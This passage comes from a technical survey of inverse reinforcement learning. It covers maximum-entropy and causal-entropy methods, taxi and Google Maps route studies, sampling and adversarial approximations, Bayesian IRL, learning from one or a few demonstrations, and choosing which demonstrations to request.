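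The observer can also infer the wrong reward. Suppose the observer sees the driver take the shortcut only one time in a hundred. A very low reward for the terrible outcome can't make the shortcut this rare, because it only removes that outcome's term from the sum. To fit the data, the observer would have to assign the lucky outcome a reward of −3.9 or less, and would conclude that the driver dislikes arriving early.

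The trouble comes from what the entropy counts. The entropy of a distribution over trajectories is partly due to the driver's choices and partly due to chance, and maximising the total favours roads with unpredictable outcomes. Ziebart later replaced it with causal entropy, which adds up only the randomness of each action given the state in which the driver chooses it. Maximising causal entropy under the same feature constraint leads to the soft Bellman recursion, written here for any temperature:

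Q_h(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ E[V_{h+1}(s′)]

V_h(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q_h(s, a)/β)

π_h(a|s) = exp((Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s))/β)

V is zero after the last step, and the learner works backwards from there. The first line averages over the possible outcomes before the second exponentiates, so the shortcut now has a value of −49.5 and the driver avoids it. The 2008 approximation exponentiated first and then averaged. When each action has only one possible outcome, the two versions agree.

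*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) gives a cleaner justification for the older formula. Among all distributions that match the feature averages, the formula defines the one closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence to the distribution that the transition probabilities alone would produce. However, there may be no policy that can achieve it.

### Which ambiguity the principle settles

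The maximum-entropy principle selects a distribution over trajectories, such as habit 3 in the table. It cannot distinguish between the three rewards that explained the driver's habits at the ring road, because all three produce the same distribution and therefore the same entropy. Authors nonetheless often present maximum entropy as the solution to reward ambiguity. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) introduces it this way, and Snoswell and colleagues write that it leads to a unique set of reward parameters.

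If the weights are unique, it is because of the choice of features. With a single weight, on minutes, only −0.128 fits. If every state-action pair has its own free reward, the learner again cannot narrow down the whole family of compatible rewards.

### Taxis in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over twelve weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as states, and over 900,000 transitions between them, so a driver had about three options at a time. Each trip had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. After discarding short, circular and noisy trips, they trained on a fifth of the rest, or about 1,850 trips, and tested on the other 7,403.

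| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Ordinary Q-values, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning, an earlier method, looks for weights under which the demonstrated route beats all others by a clear margin. Maximum entropy's advantage over ordinary Q-values is statistically significant but only about one percentage point of distance. Most of the improvement comes from learning weights at all, instead of assuming that drivers want the fastest route. There were only 22 weights to learn, so it fits the theory that so few trips were enough for such a large network. The researchers also saved computation by comparing each trip with a fixed class of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones.

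### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) later applied the same approach at a far larger scale, using 110 million training trips on a road network with 200 million states. The largest reward model had 360 million parameters, and training took 1.4 GPU-years.

They had a practical reason to infer a reward instead of a policy. One table of S × A rewards serves all destinations. A policy would need separate action probabilities for each destination, so its table would grow with S²A. Google can compute the rewards in advance and answer each request with a fast search algorithm.

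The baseline was travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the traveller's entire route. By this measure, the learned rewards improved accuracy by a relative 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from about 43% of trips to about 50%.

In nine test cities, the baseline matched 42.7% of driving routes. Maximum entropy matched 45.2% with a linear reward and 50.1% with a neural network plus a free parameter for every road segment. With that same reward model, Barnes and colleagues' own algorithm added only 0.2 percentage points. Most of the gain therefore came from the richer reward model, which could be fitted because demonstrations were abundant.

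Some of those free values do not describe preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a road as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so training gave that segment a large bonus. A model with only the free segment values also matched 49.2% of routes exactly, but it gave the actual routes much lower probabilities than the linear model did. It would be good for recommending one route but poor for estimating how strongly people prefer it.

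### Computing the normaliser exactly

The gradient requires the model's expected feature totals, which depend on every alternative in the normaliser. The soft Bellman recursion avoids listing the alternatives. For a town with 100 locations and four options at each of 15 decisions, it computes 100 × 4 × 15 = 6,000 action values. A second pass, running forwards through the trip, then gives the expected number of visits to each location.

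This adds no error if the learner knows the transition probabilities, but the learner must repeat the computation at every gradient step. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of actions, and the states must be few enough to list. Snoswell and colleagues found that the published 2008 algorithm only approximates the visit frequencies, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. Their exact replacement takes time proportional to the length of the longest demonstration, and it recovered rewards more accurately in their experiments.

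When trips have no fixed length, the normaliser includes routes with any number of detours and can be infinite. If there are A ways to continue at every junction, there are about A^k routes of k steps. When each step has a reward of −c, their combined weight is about A^k exp(−ck/β), so the sum is finite only if c is greater than β log A. A large action set can therefore leave the model undefined even though every step has a negative reward. Barnes and colleagues ran into convergence problems and sudden jumps in the training loss when rewards came close to zero, and controlled them with careful starting values, learning rates and stopping rules.

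They also shortened the slow part of the computation by using soft choices for only the first few steps, then assuming that the driver takes the best route to the destination. With ten soft steps, the algorithm was most accurate and trained 70% faster than full maximum entropy. They suggest that it may have been most accurate because people weigh all the routes nearby but make rough approximations further ahead.

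### Replacing the sum with a few alternatives

The crudest shortcut is to use the single most likely trajectory instead of the average over all trajectories, as *A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections* (2021) does. This takes one run of an ordinary planner and is reasonable when one trajectory has nearly all the probability, but it fails with the commuter's three routes. Any negative weight on minutes makes the 20-minute route the most likely, so the gradient is 23 − 20 = +3, which raises the weight. Any positive weight makes the 30-minute route the most likely, and the gradient of −7 lowers the weight again, so it hovers around zero and never reaches −0.128.

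*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaces the sum over all possible trajectories with a sum over a generated set that starts from the same state as the human driver. The amount of computation then depends on the size of this set, not on the number of possible actions. Leaving out trajectories the driver could have taken introduces error, because the model gives them zero probability.

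In the 1970s, while modelling where people choose to live, the economist Daniel McFadden showed that an analyst can estimate a choice model by comparing the chosen home with a random sample of the others. This works because, in the soft-optimal model, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. If a person picks one option out of 1,000, the analyst can draw nine of the others at random and compute the probability of the choice among those ten. If every rejected option is equally likely to be drawn, the estimated weights still converge on the right values. Otherwise, each option needs a correction for how likely the analyst would have been to draw the same sample if that option had been chosen.

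Sampling the options reduces precision because most rejected options never enter the comparison, so the analyst needs more observed choices for the same accuracy. The argument also fails if people do not follow the soft-optimal formula. In sequential problems, the analyst must still know the long-run value of each sampled option. Sampling whole trajectories avoids this when outcomes are certain, because a trajectory's reward is then the sum of the rewards along it.

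### Importance sampling

Another approach is to draw trajectories from a convenient distribution q and reweight them. Each sampled trajectory gets the weight exp(w·φ(τ))/q(τ), and the weighted average of the features estimates their expected value under the model. The estimate becomes exact as the sample grows, but it can be very poor if q rarely produces the trajectories that are likely under the model.

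If one of 1,000 options has a value 10β above the others, which are all equal, its exponentiated value is about 22,000 times that of any other option. Counting each of the others as 1, the normaliser is about 23,000. A uniform sample of 100 options misses the best one nine times in ten, and the estimate of the normaliser is then 1,000. When the sample includes it, the estimate is about 221,000. The average over many samples is right, but any single estimate is wrong by a factor of at least nine.

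Relative entropy IRL, which Boularias and colleagues introduced in 2011, draws its trajectories from a baseline policy. The learner needs no model of the environment, because the transition probabilities cancel in the importance weights. Snoswell and colleagues show that the method favours distributions close to the baseline, so the inferred reward depends partly on which baseline the modeller chose. They warn that using the same estimator for maximum entropy may give too much weight to short trajectories.

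Guided cost learning, which Finn and colleagues proposed in 2016, improves q after each change to the reward. It runs a few steps of reinforcement learning to move the sampling policy toward trajectories with high reward, which reduces the error without solving the full planning problem each time. According to Gleave and Toyer, the method needed several additional techniques to work in practice, including mixing an approximation of the demonstrator's trajectories into q. It still assumes that outcomes are certain.

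### A classifier in place of the normaliser

Generative adversarial imitation learning (Ho and Ermon, 2016) never computes the normaliser. A classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's, while the learner's policy is trained to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. The method can handle large and continuous action sets because the policy only has to produce actions, but it requires a great deal of interaction with the environment. The error depends on how well both networks train, and Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022) note in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such training often has trouble converging.

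A later variant, adversarial IRL, builds a reward into the discriminator. The discriminator estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator as exp(g(s, a))/(exp(g(s, a)) + π(a|s)), where g is the learned reward and π is the learner's policy. If training succeeds, the learner's pairs become indistinguishable from the demonstrator's, so the discriminator outputs one half everywhere and g(s, a) equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. This is one of the compatible rewards, but it contains no more information than a cloned policy would. Learning a reward that transfers to a new environment requires further assumptions, such as that the reward depends only on the state.

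Good behaviour is weak evidence that these methods have learned the right reward. Gleave and Toyer describe implementations whose networks can output only positive rewards during an episode and that give no reward after it ends. In a simulated hopping task where the episode ends if the robot falls, a constant positive reward is enough to produce seemingly competent hopping.

### Sampling a few steps at a time

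Xu, Gao and Hsu sample short sequences of actions instead of whole trajectories, which are much harder to sample well. From the current state, the learner draws random control sequences, each K steps long, weights them by their exponentiated reward and compares them with the demonstrated segments from the same point in time. It then updates the reward, takes one step and repeats. The method outperformed several established IRL algorithms in most of their simulated control tasks.

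The learner needs a simulator that it can reset to any state it reaches, and it finds solutions that are good over K steps but not necessarily over the whole task. Xu, Gao and Hsu prove that if the divergence from the demonstrator is below ε at each step, then after T steps the learner's and demonstrator's distributions over states differ by less than T√(ε/2), on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound grows linearly with T, whereas the standard bound for behavioural cloning grows with T². Several of their tasks last 1,000 steps, and at that length the new bound is informative only if ε is below two millionths.

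### Likelihood and the min-max objective

There are two common ways to state what the weights should achieve. One is to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrated actions. The other, behind both the causal method and adversarial imitation, is to minimise J(w) − w·φ̄, as in the analysis of linear rewards above. This is a min-max problem, because J(w), the best achievable total, is itself a maximum over policies. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* establishes exactly how the two are related. For a single trip τ,

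−β log(probability of the actions taken) = J(w) − w·φ(τ) + luck

Luck is the sum, over the steps of a trip, of V at the next state minus the average V over the possible next states. Its average is zero, so the two objectives have the same solution with unlimited data. If transitions are deterministic and the starting point is fixed, luck is zero on every trip and the objectives also agree on finite data. With random transitions and few demonstrations, they can have different solutions.

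They also differ in how hard they are to optimise. The min-max objective is always convex, while the negative log-likelihood can have several local minima. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved these results and give an example with a single two-step trip and two unknown rewards. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at the reward values (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2). At the midpoint, (−1, 3), it is 1.64, which is higher than at both ends and therefore impossible for a convex function.

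The choice of method matters most when outcomes depend mostly on chance. When the two roads led to a quiet street almost equally often, the min-max method needed far more demonstrations, partly because it ignores which road the driver chose. The likelihood uses that choice, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that it would avoid the need for extra demonstrations. But a learner that maximises the likelihood may get stuck at a local maximum. No one yet knows whether any method can be both efficient with data and practical to compute.

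The two objectives coincide even on finite data if the learner allows the reward β log π(a|s) for every policy π in some class. Both then amount to behavioural cloning with that policy class. Any reduction in the number of demonstrations needed therefore comes from using a simple enough reward class, not from maximum entropy itself.

### A wrong temperature

Most methods fix the temperature β in advance, usually at 1. Dividing every reward and value in the soft Bellman recursion by β removes β from the equations, so behaviour depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature. A learner that assumes the wrong β but can scale the weights freely will fit the demonstrations just as well, but its weights will all be too large or too small by the same factor.

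For many purposes this is harmless. The inferred number of minutes that a driver would give up to save a euro stays the same, and so does the best route. The scale matters when the inferred reward is compared with something measured in fixed units. The driver with β = 5 has a 73% chance of choosing a route that is five minutes faster, but an observer who assumes β = 1 will infer a difference of only one unit. If the observer reads that unit as one minute and weighs it against a safety penalty, also in minutes, the driver's wish to save time will count for a fifth of what it should.

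Using a single β for people who differ in carefulness is a more serious problem. Suppose two drivers have the same preferences, but one has β = 1 and the other β = 5, and an observer pools equal numbers of their choices. The pooled drivers take the better route 86% of the time when it is better by five minutes and 64% of the time when it is better by one minute. Under the soft-optimal formula, these shares imply that the first difference is about 3.2 times the second, although the true ratio is five. More data from the same two drivers would not correct this. The same error could affect the taxi study, which fitted one set of weights to 25 drivers.

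## Learning from one or a few demonstrations

Ziebart and colleagues trained their model on about 1,850 taxi trips, and Google used 110 million. Many learners will have far less data. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (Chiang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) gives as examples operations so rare that only one demonstration by a surgeon may exist, and drivers who must steady a car after a tyre blowout.

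If the outcome of every action is certain and the task always starts in the same state, a learner can do exactly as well as the demonstrator by replaying the actions from one recording. Replaying them teaches the learner nothing about the demonstrator's preferences. For example, a commuter recorded driving to work along the lake may enjoy the view, may be avoiding roadworks or may have missed a turn. The route could also result from a mistaken belief or a bad habit. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) allows for both, and notes that a few actions are then often not enough to identify a single set of preferences.

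A learner therefore needs other evidence to infer the preference. It can start from assumptions about what people usually want, practise in the environment, study demonstrations of related tasks, or look at the state people have left the world in.

### Three destinations and one trip

Suppose a driver leaves home and passes three junctions, each with a choice of two roads. The observer considers three possible destinations and assumes the driver is soft-optimal with β = 2 minutes. The table shows how many minutes the chosen road saves over the other, with the probability of that choice in brackets.

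| Destination | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 | Probability of all three choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 4 (88%) | 2 (73%) | 2 (73%) | 0.471 |
| Gym | 4 (88%) | 0 (50%) | −2 (27%) | 0.118 |
| Airport | −4 (12%) | 2 (73%) | 0 (50%) | 0.044 |

The last column is the product of the three probabilities, which is how *Showing versus Doing* computes the probability of a trajectory under a given reward. Bayes' rule multiplies each product by the destination's prior probability, then divides by the sum of the results so that they add up to one. If the observer starts with equal probabilities for the three destinations, the updated probabilities are 74% for the office, 19% for the gym and 7% for the airport.

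Now suppose it is Saturday, and the observer starts with 80% for the gym and 10% for each of the others. After the same trip, the observer gives the gym 65%, the office 32% and the airport 3%. The observer now favors a different destination only because the prior changed.

With either prior, the trip multiplies the odds of the office against the gym by about four. Equal odds become four to one, and odds of one to eight become one to two. If the driver makes the same choices on five Saturdays, the odds grow by a factor of almost 1,000, and both observers are more than 99% sure of the office.

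Observing more trips does not always identify the destination. If there is a nursery next door to the office, every trip is equally probable under either destination, so the odds between them remain the prior odds. A destination that the observer did not list as a possibility keeps a probability of zero.

### A prior over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this calculation to entire reward functions. Bayesian IRL returns a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of every reward R after the demonstrations:

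P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) · exp( Σ Q*(s, a) / β )

The sum runs over the N demonstrated state-action pairs, and Q* is the long-run value of an action under reward R if all later choices are optimal. (Ramachandran and Amir write α for 1/β.) The demonstrator may make mistakes, and the learner does not need to know the demonstrator's whole policy. For states the demonstrator never reached, the learner relies on the prior.

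The formula omits the normaliser of the soft-optimal action probability, which Ramachandran and Amir treat as a constant even though it depends on the reward. A reward that is high everywhere then seems probable because it raises every Q-value, although it explains none of the choices. *Showing versus Doing* and the table above both include the normaliser.

The prior should reflect the kind of problem. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the learner knows nothing about the reward in advance, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, both of which peak at zero, when most states probably have almost no reward. For tasks with a goal, they suggest a prior with peaks at both ends of the scale, since a few states should have high rewards and the rest low ones. Ramachandran and Amir also show that an algorithm can use a prior implicitly, since Ng and Russell's algorithm, applied to a complete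 optimal policy, returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior.

The most probable reward can be a poor summary when several very different rewards are plausible. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner that has to act should average the rewards over the posterior and follow the best policy for that average. This minimises the expected loss because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward.

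Finding the average is harder because the posterior has an exact formula only in a few special cases, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so learners have to approximate it. Ramachandran and Amir draw samples by a random walk. At each step, their algorithm proposes a small change to the reward, checks whether the current best policy is still the best and updates it if necessary. It then accepts or rejects the change based on how probable the new reward is compared with the old one.

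They proved that with a uniform prior this walk comes within ε of the posterior in about S² log(1/ε) steps, provided that no reward is larger than order 1/S. They argue that this condition does not limit the result, since one can rescale the rewards afterwards. At a fixed temperature, however, such small rewards make the demonstrator's choices nearly random. The bounds in the proof then imply that no reward function can be more than a constant factor more probable than any other. The guarantee therefore covers only cases in which the demonstrations have barely changed the learner's prior beliefs.

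In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, Bayesian IRL recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies. The demonstrators were slightly imperfect by design. One type had not finished learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

A separate experiment compared priors in simulated adventure games, where a player searches a dungeon for treasure. States that differ in one detail usually have similar rewards in these games. For example, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the player has the treasure. A prior that linked the rewards of such neighbouring states gave significantly smaller errors than a uniform or Gaussian prior.

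A list of three destinations, or even a table of S rewards, allows only a narrow set of hypotheses. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) instead infers short Python programs, which can express subgoals, the order of steps and limits on positions. It tests each program by how well a robot planner with limited abilities, given that program, would account for the demonstration. A larger set of hypotheses is less likely to exclude the truth, but more of those hypotheses will fit a single demonstration.

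### Goals learned by practice

A learner can also find out in advance what the pursuit of each goal looks like. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, let a simulated robot practise without any rewards or demonstrations. The robot picks a rarely visited state as its goal, tries to reach it and repeats this many times. It knows which goal it was pursuing on each attempt, so it can use the attempts to train a network that infers goals from trajectories. When a demonstration arrives, the robot infers the goal and heads for it without further practice. ("Zero-shot" refers to the absence of further practice, as the method does need one demonstration.)

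The inference follows from the maximum-entropy model. If g is a goal and r_g(τ) is the total reward that trajectory τ earns under that goal, then

P(g | τ) ∝ P(g) · exp(r_g(τ)) / Z_g

where Z_g is the normaliser for goal g. It corrects for how easy the goal is to reach. Suppose there are 100 possible trips through a town, 50 of which pass the main square, while only two reach the hilltop. Reaching the goal is worth 3, and missing it is worth nothing. A driver passes the square and then goes up the hill. Without the normaliser, both goals explain the trip equally well. But Z is about 1,054 for the square and 138 for the hilltop, so the trip is 7.6 times as probable if the driver wanted the hilltop. The more trips the driver could have taken without going up the hill, the stronger this evidence becomes, so here a large set of alternatives helps the learner.

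Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier method can identify the wrong policy even if it has learned the best policy for every reward. That method infers a reward from the states the demonstrator visited and has no normaliser. Their own method scored higher than this and the other baselines in simulated tasks with a robot ant, a reaching arm and a pushing arm. The demonstrators in those tests were policies trained to reach goals, so the assumption that a goal explains the behaviour was true by design.

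They also tested demonstrators with ordinary rewards, which made the ant run forward, jump or flip. The new method still came closer to the demonstrator's score than the earlier methods did, but the researchers first had to widen the definition of a goal to include the height, speed and rotation of the ant's body. They acknowledge that the method needs a simulator and that not all rewards are goals. The commuter's preference for the lake road, for instance, concerns the route, not the destination.

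### The state of the world as evidence

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) shows how a robot can infer people's preferences without demonstrations, from the state their past choices have left the environment in. In its standard example, the robot finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a room that people have been crossing for years. They must have been walking around the vase, so they probably want it intact.

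Suppose that walking straight through the vase saves a minute, and that β is one minute. A resident who doesn't care about the vase goes around it 27% of the time, while one who would give up five minutes to save it goes around it 98% of the time. After a single crossing, an intact vase is 3.7 times as probable if the resident cares. After ten crossings, it is about 400,000 times as probable, so a single observation of the room provides the evidence of ten choices that nobody recorded.

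The algorithm of Shah and colleagues finds the reward weights that make the present state most probable. It computes this probability by adding up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to that state, using the maximum causal entropy model for the resident's behaviour. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the present state as itself a choice from all the states that the world could have been in.

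Shah and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In each, the robot added the inferred reward to an incomplete one it had been given, such as a reward for reaching a door. The robot avoided the vase. It also left a moving toy train alone, whereas a rival method that penalised every change to the scene broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. The robot inferred from two apples in a basket that it should pick more, and from a missing battery and a running train that it should keep the train supplied with batteries. In the battery world, it could hardly tell whether the person wanted the train to run or disliked batteries, since either would explain what it saw.

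The method failed when the vase stood far from any route the resident would have taken. The vase would have been intact whether or not the resident cared about it, so the robot learned almost nothing about that preference and broke the vase. The failure disappeared when the robot did not know where the resident had started, because it then considered starting points from which the vase would have been in the way.

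The conclusions also depend on how long the robot thinks people have been acting. It learns little if it assumes too short a time. When it assumes too long a time, an intact vase is even stronger evidence that someone cared, but two apples in 100 steps suggest that nobody much wanted apples. The method also requires known transition probabilities and hand-written features, because the robot has to know what the world would have looked like without people's efforts. Shah and colleagues add that some things people value do not result from their choices. For example, the method would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because they did not put it there.

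### Imitating a single demonstration

Research on single demonstrations has mostly addressed the easier task of reproducing the demonstrator's behavior. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), described in the previous section, rewards a learner for state-action pairs that resemble the demonstrator's. A single trajectory provides few pairs for comparison, so a learner that strays from it gets little indication of how to return.

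Chiang and colleagues' method, TDIL, also rewards states next to the path. It trains a classifier D to judge whether the learner could get from one state to another in a single step. The positive examples are consecutive states from the learner's own practice, and the negative ones are random pairs and consecutive states in reverse order. The reward for arriving in a state s′ is

r(s′) = Σ_i D(s′, s_i)

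where s₁, s₂ and so on are the demonstrated states. The sum is roughly the number of demonstrated states within one step of s′. Other methods reward geometric closeness, which can mislead a learner when there are obstacles. In a small grid world, a learner with such a reward got stuck on the wrong side of a wall, right next to the goal.

In the main tests, five bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator had to move forward. The demonstrator was a policy trained on the true reward. Each method had one demonstration and 3 million steps of practice, and was run five times with different random seeds. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the demonstrator's.

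| Task | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | f-IRL | PWIL | CFIL | TDIL | Demonstrator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1% | 5% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 102% | 15,251 |
| Hopper | 12% | 78% | 90% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 4,114 |
| Ant | 15% | 15% | 85% | 85% | 89% | 104% | 6,561 |
| Humanoid | 7% | 10% | – | 94% | 91% | 108% | 5,855 |
| Walker2d | 5% | 9% | 78% | 55% | 39% | 103% | 6,123 |

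GAIL, f-IRL and CFIL are adversarial methods, and PWIL uses geometric distance. Chiang and colleagues left out f-IRL's Humanoid result because it performed too poorly. The TDIL column shows results for a version that mixes the new reward with GAIL's. A version that adds behavioural cloning instead scored between 98% and 103%. With the new reward alone, the average on Ant fell to 61%, so closeness to the path was not always enough.

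TDIL also learned to unlatch and open a door with a simulated robot hand, succeeding every time, while f-IRL and CFIL mostly failed completely.

Chiang and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best version of each policy saved during training for the scores in the table, which someone who has only a recording can't do. For that case, they propose using the ratio between the learner's total surrogate reward and the demonstrator's, which rose and fell with the true score in their tests.

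One demonstration was enough to reproduce a fixed task, and using two or three did not improve the results. A single trajectory (n = 1) in these tasks can contain 1,000 state-action pairs (N = 1,000), and the learner also collects 3 million samples from the environment.

The learned reward is a surrogate, however, and need not resemble the demonstrator's preferences. It rewards the learner for returning to the recorded path, even when there is a shorter way to the goal. Such a learner would always take the commuter's route along the lake. Chiang and colleagues left out the other robot hand tasks because their goal changes from one attempt to the next, and a learner that has seen only one goal cannot work out how its behaviour should depend on the goal.

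An earlier method, *RIDM* (Pavse, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), completely separates imitation from preference. The robot learns how to do the task from one recording of the demonstrator's joint angles, without the actions, but the designers supply the reward. The robot tries to reach each recorded position in turn and adjusts its controls to increase that reward. This let it outdo its demonstrators in simulated robot football, where it learned to walk at 0.81 metres per second from a team whose robots walked at 0.69.

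### Demonstrations of related tasks

A learner with a few demonstrations of one task may have many of others. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, use both kinds of data to learn a reward with two parts:

r(s, a, s′) = d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

The network d learns from demonstrations of different tasks. Given a complete demonstration of one task and a single state-action pair, it estimates whether the pair comes from an expert at the same task. To do this, it must learn what experts at different tasks have in common and how to identify the task from a demonstration. The function p estimates how many time steps separate a state from the nearest expert state. It learns from the few demonstrations of the target task and from the robot's own practice. The second term therefore rewards the robot for moving back toward expert states, and λ sets its weight.

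Liu and Zhang tested the method on a maze, a block-stacking task and seven tasks for a simulated robot arm. Starting positions varied, and the table and surrounding objects also varied in the arm tasks. The learner had 200 demonstrations for each related task, with three related tasks for the maze, three for stacking and ten for the arm. The results table compares the method's success rate with that of the best of nine other methods on each task.

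| Task | Demonstrations of this task | Liu and Zhang | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| Block stacking | 25 | 61.6% | 25.9% |
| Open drawer | 5 | 94.1% | 66.4% |
| Lock door | 10 | 57.6% | 52.0% |
| Unlock door | 5 | 78.6% | 61.4% |
| Slide plate back | 5 | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| Open door | 2 | 97.0% | 50.2% |
| Pull lever | 25 | 93.2% | 52.2% |
| Press button behind wall | 10 | 90.5% | 69.0% |

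The average is 81.2%, on average 24.7 percentage points above the best rival on each task. Some of the averages are uncertain. For locking the door, the 95% confidence interval extends almost 32 points in either direction, so that result is not evidence of an advantage. No rival did well on every task. The best overall, a form of behavioural cloning that also used the related tasks, averaged 40.7%, ahead of GAIL at 35.9%. When demonstrations are this scarce and conditions vary this much, inferring a reward from the demonstrations works no better than copying them unless the learner has other information.

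When Liu and Zhang removed the related tasks, performance fell in most cases to about that of the distance term alone. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, their method averaged 85% on five tasks, compared with 70% for the standard methods. They no longer see a clear advantage for their method with that many demonstrations.

They also point out that the learned reward cannot train a new policy from scratch, because it is trained alongside one particular policy. It therefore lacks the main advantage Ng and Russell claimed for rewards, which is that they transfer.

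Earlier work on few-shot IRL mostly used meta-learning, in which a learner trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Liu and Zhang trace two approaches to 2019. Kelvin Xu and colleagues learned a starting point for the reward function that a single gradient step can adapt to a new task. Lantao Yu and colleagues, and Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues, trained a network that summarises each task as a short code, along with a reward function that takes this code as input. Both approaches replace the hand-written priors of Ramachandran and Amir with priors learned from other tasks.

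Yu and colleagues' method averaged 11.0% in Liu and Zhang's comparison, but the conditions did not suit it. The method is meant for adapting to many new tasks. Here only one task counted, yet the method had to divide a fixed amount of practice among all the training tasks. It also needs access to the environment of every training task, which is often harder to get than recordings. For example, someone may have recordings of a cleaning robot in dozens of homes but be unable to put the furniture back as it was so that the robot can practice there.

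### Where the missing data come from

One objection to these methods is that they still need the data and only collect it elsewhere. Picking out one of a million possible rewards takes about 20 bits of information. If related tasks have narrowed the candidates to eight, the new demonstrations need to supply only 3 bits, but the other 17 came from demonstrations of the related tasks. Chiang and colleagues object that those demonstrations also need experts and may be too expensive to collect. Their own method instead needs 3 million steps of practice. No one can practise a rare operation or a tyre blowout for that many steps outside a simulator, so their motivating examples depend on a good simulator.

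Data from other sources are often much easier to get than demonstrations of the task itself. Demonstrations of related tasks were easy to get in Liu and Zhang's experiments because planners and scripted controllers produced them all. Practice is also easy wherever a simulator is accurate enough, and observing the state of a room takes no effort. The advantage is much smaller if each related demonstration takes an hour of a surgeon's time, or if a robot has to practise next to people.

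Easily collected data help only if they are relevant to what the learner needs to learn. Practice shows the learner where actions lead, which is most of what it needs to reproduce a fixed task, but provides no evidence about what the demonstrator wants. Other people's demonstrations can provide that evidence, as long as the new person resembles them. Suppose these demonstrations have led the observer to consider the gym a million times as likely a destination as the office. A new driver who, unlike them, is going to the office would have to make ten trips like the one in the example before the observer considered the two destinations about equally likely.

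## Choosing which demonstrations to collect

The driver going to the office needed ten trips to overcome the observer's belief that the destination was the gym, but a more informative route would take fewer trips. If the driver starts from a place where the office and the gym lie in opposite directions, the chosen road at each of three junctions might save four minutes on the trip to the office and add four minutes to the trip to the gym. With the same β of 2 minutes, one such trip multiplies the odds in favor of the office by about 400 instead of four, so three trips are enough. A trip on roads that serve both destinations equally well leaves the odds unchanged, even if the driver repeats it many times. With an always-optimal demonstrator, a new demonstration is useful only if its half-space constraints rule out rewards that the earlier ones allowed.

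There are three ways to get more useful demonstrations. In active IRL, the learner picks the situation in which the demonstrator acts, such as the starting point of a trip. In environment design, the learner changes the environment, for example by closing a road. In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the reward picks demonstrations for the learner.

### Picking the situation

Requesting demonstrations where the demonstrator's actions are hardest to predict can fail badly. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) give an example in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a grid world with a jail that nobody can leave. All actions in the jail are equally good, so a soft-optimal demonstrator picks at random, and the action entropy is as high as it can be. A rule proposed by Kweon and colleagues in 2023 selects the starting state whose expected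 trajectory has the most action entropy. In this grid world, it selected the jail every time, and the learner gained nothing useful.

Other rules have subtler faults. A 2009 rule by Lopes and colleagues selects situations where the demonstrator's action probabilities are uncertain, so it may keep selecting a junction where the best road is already clear but how often the demonstrator takes it is not. Another rule selects the starting point from which the learner's current policy risks losing the most, although the uncertain decision may come much later in the trip.

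Bajgar and colleagues instead ask what the learner still needs to know to act well. Their method, PAC-EIG, sorts the learner's chosen action in each state into correct, nearly correct or wrong, compared with each alternative. It then selects the start whose demonstration should most reduce the uncertainty about these verdicts. They proved that the expected number of queries needed for a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most

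4 log 3 · S²A³(A − 1)⁴ / ( δ(1 − exp(−(1 − γ)ε/β))² )

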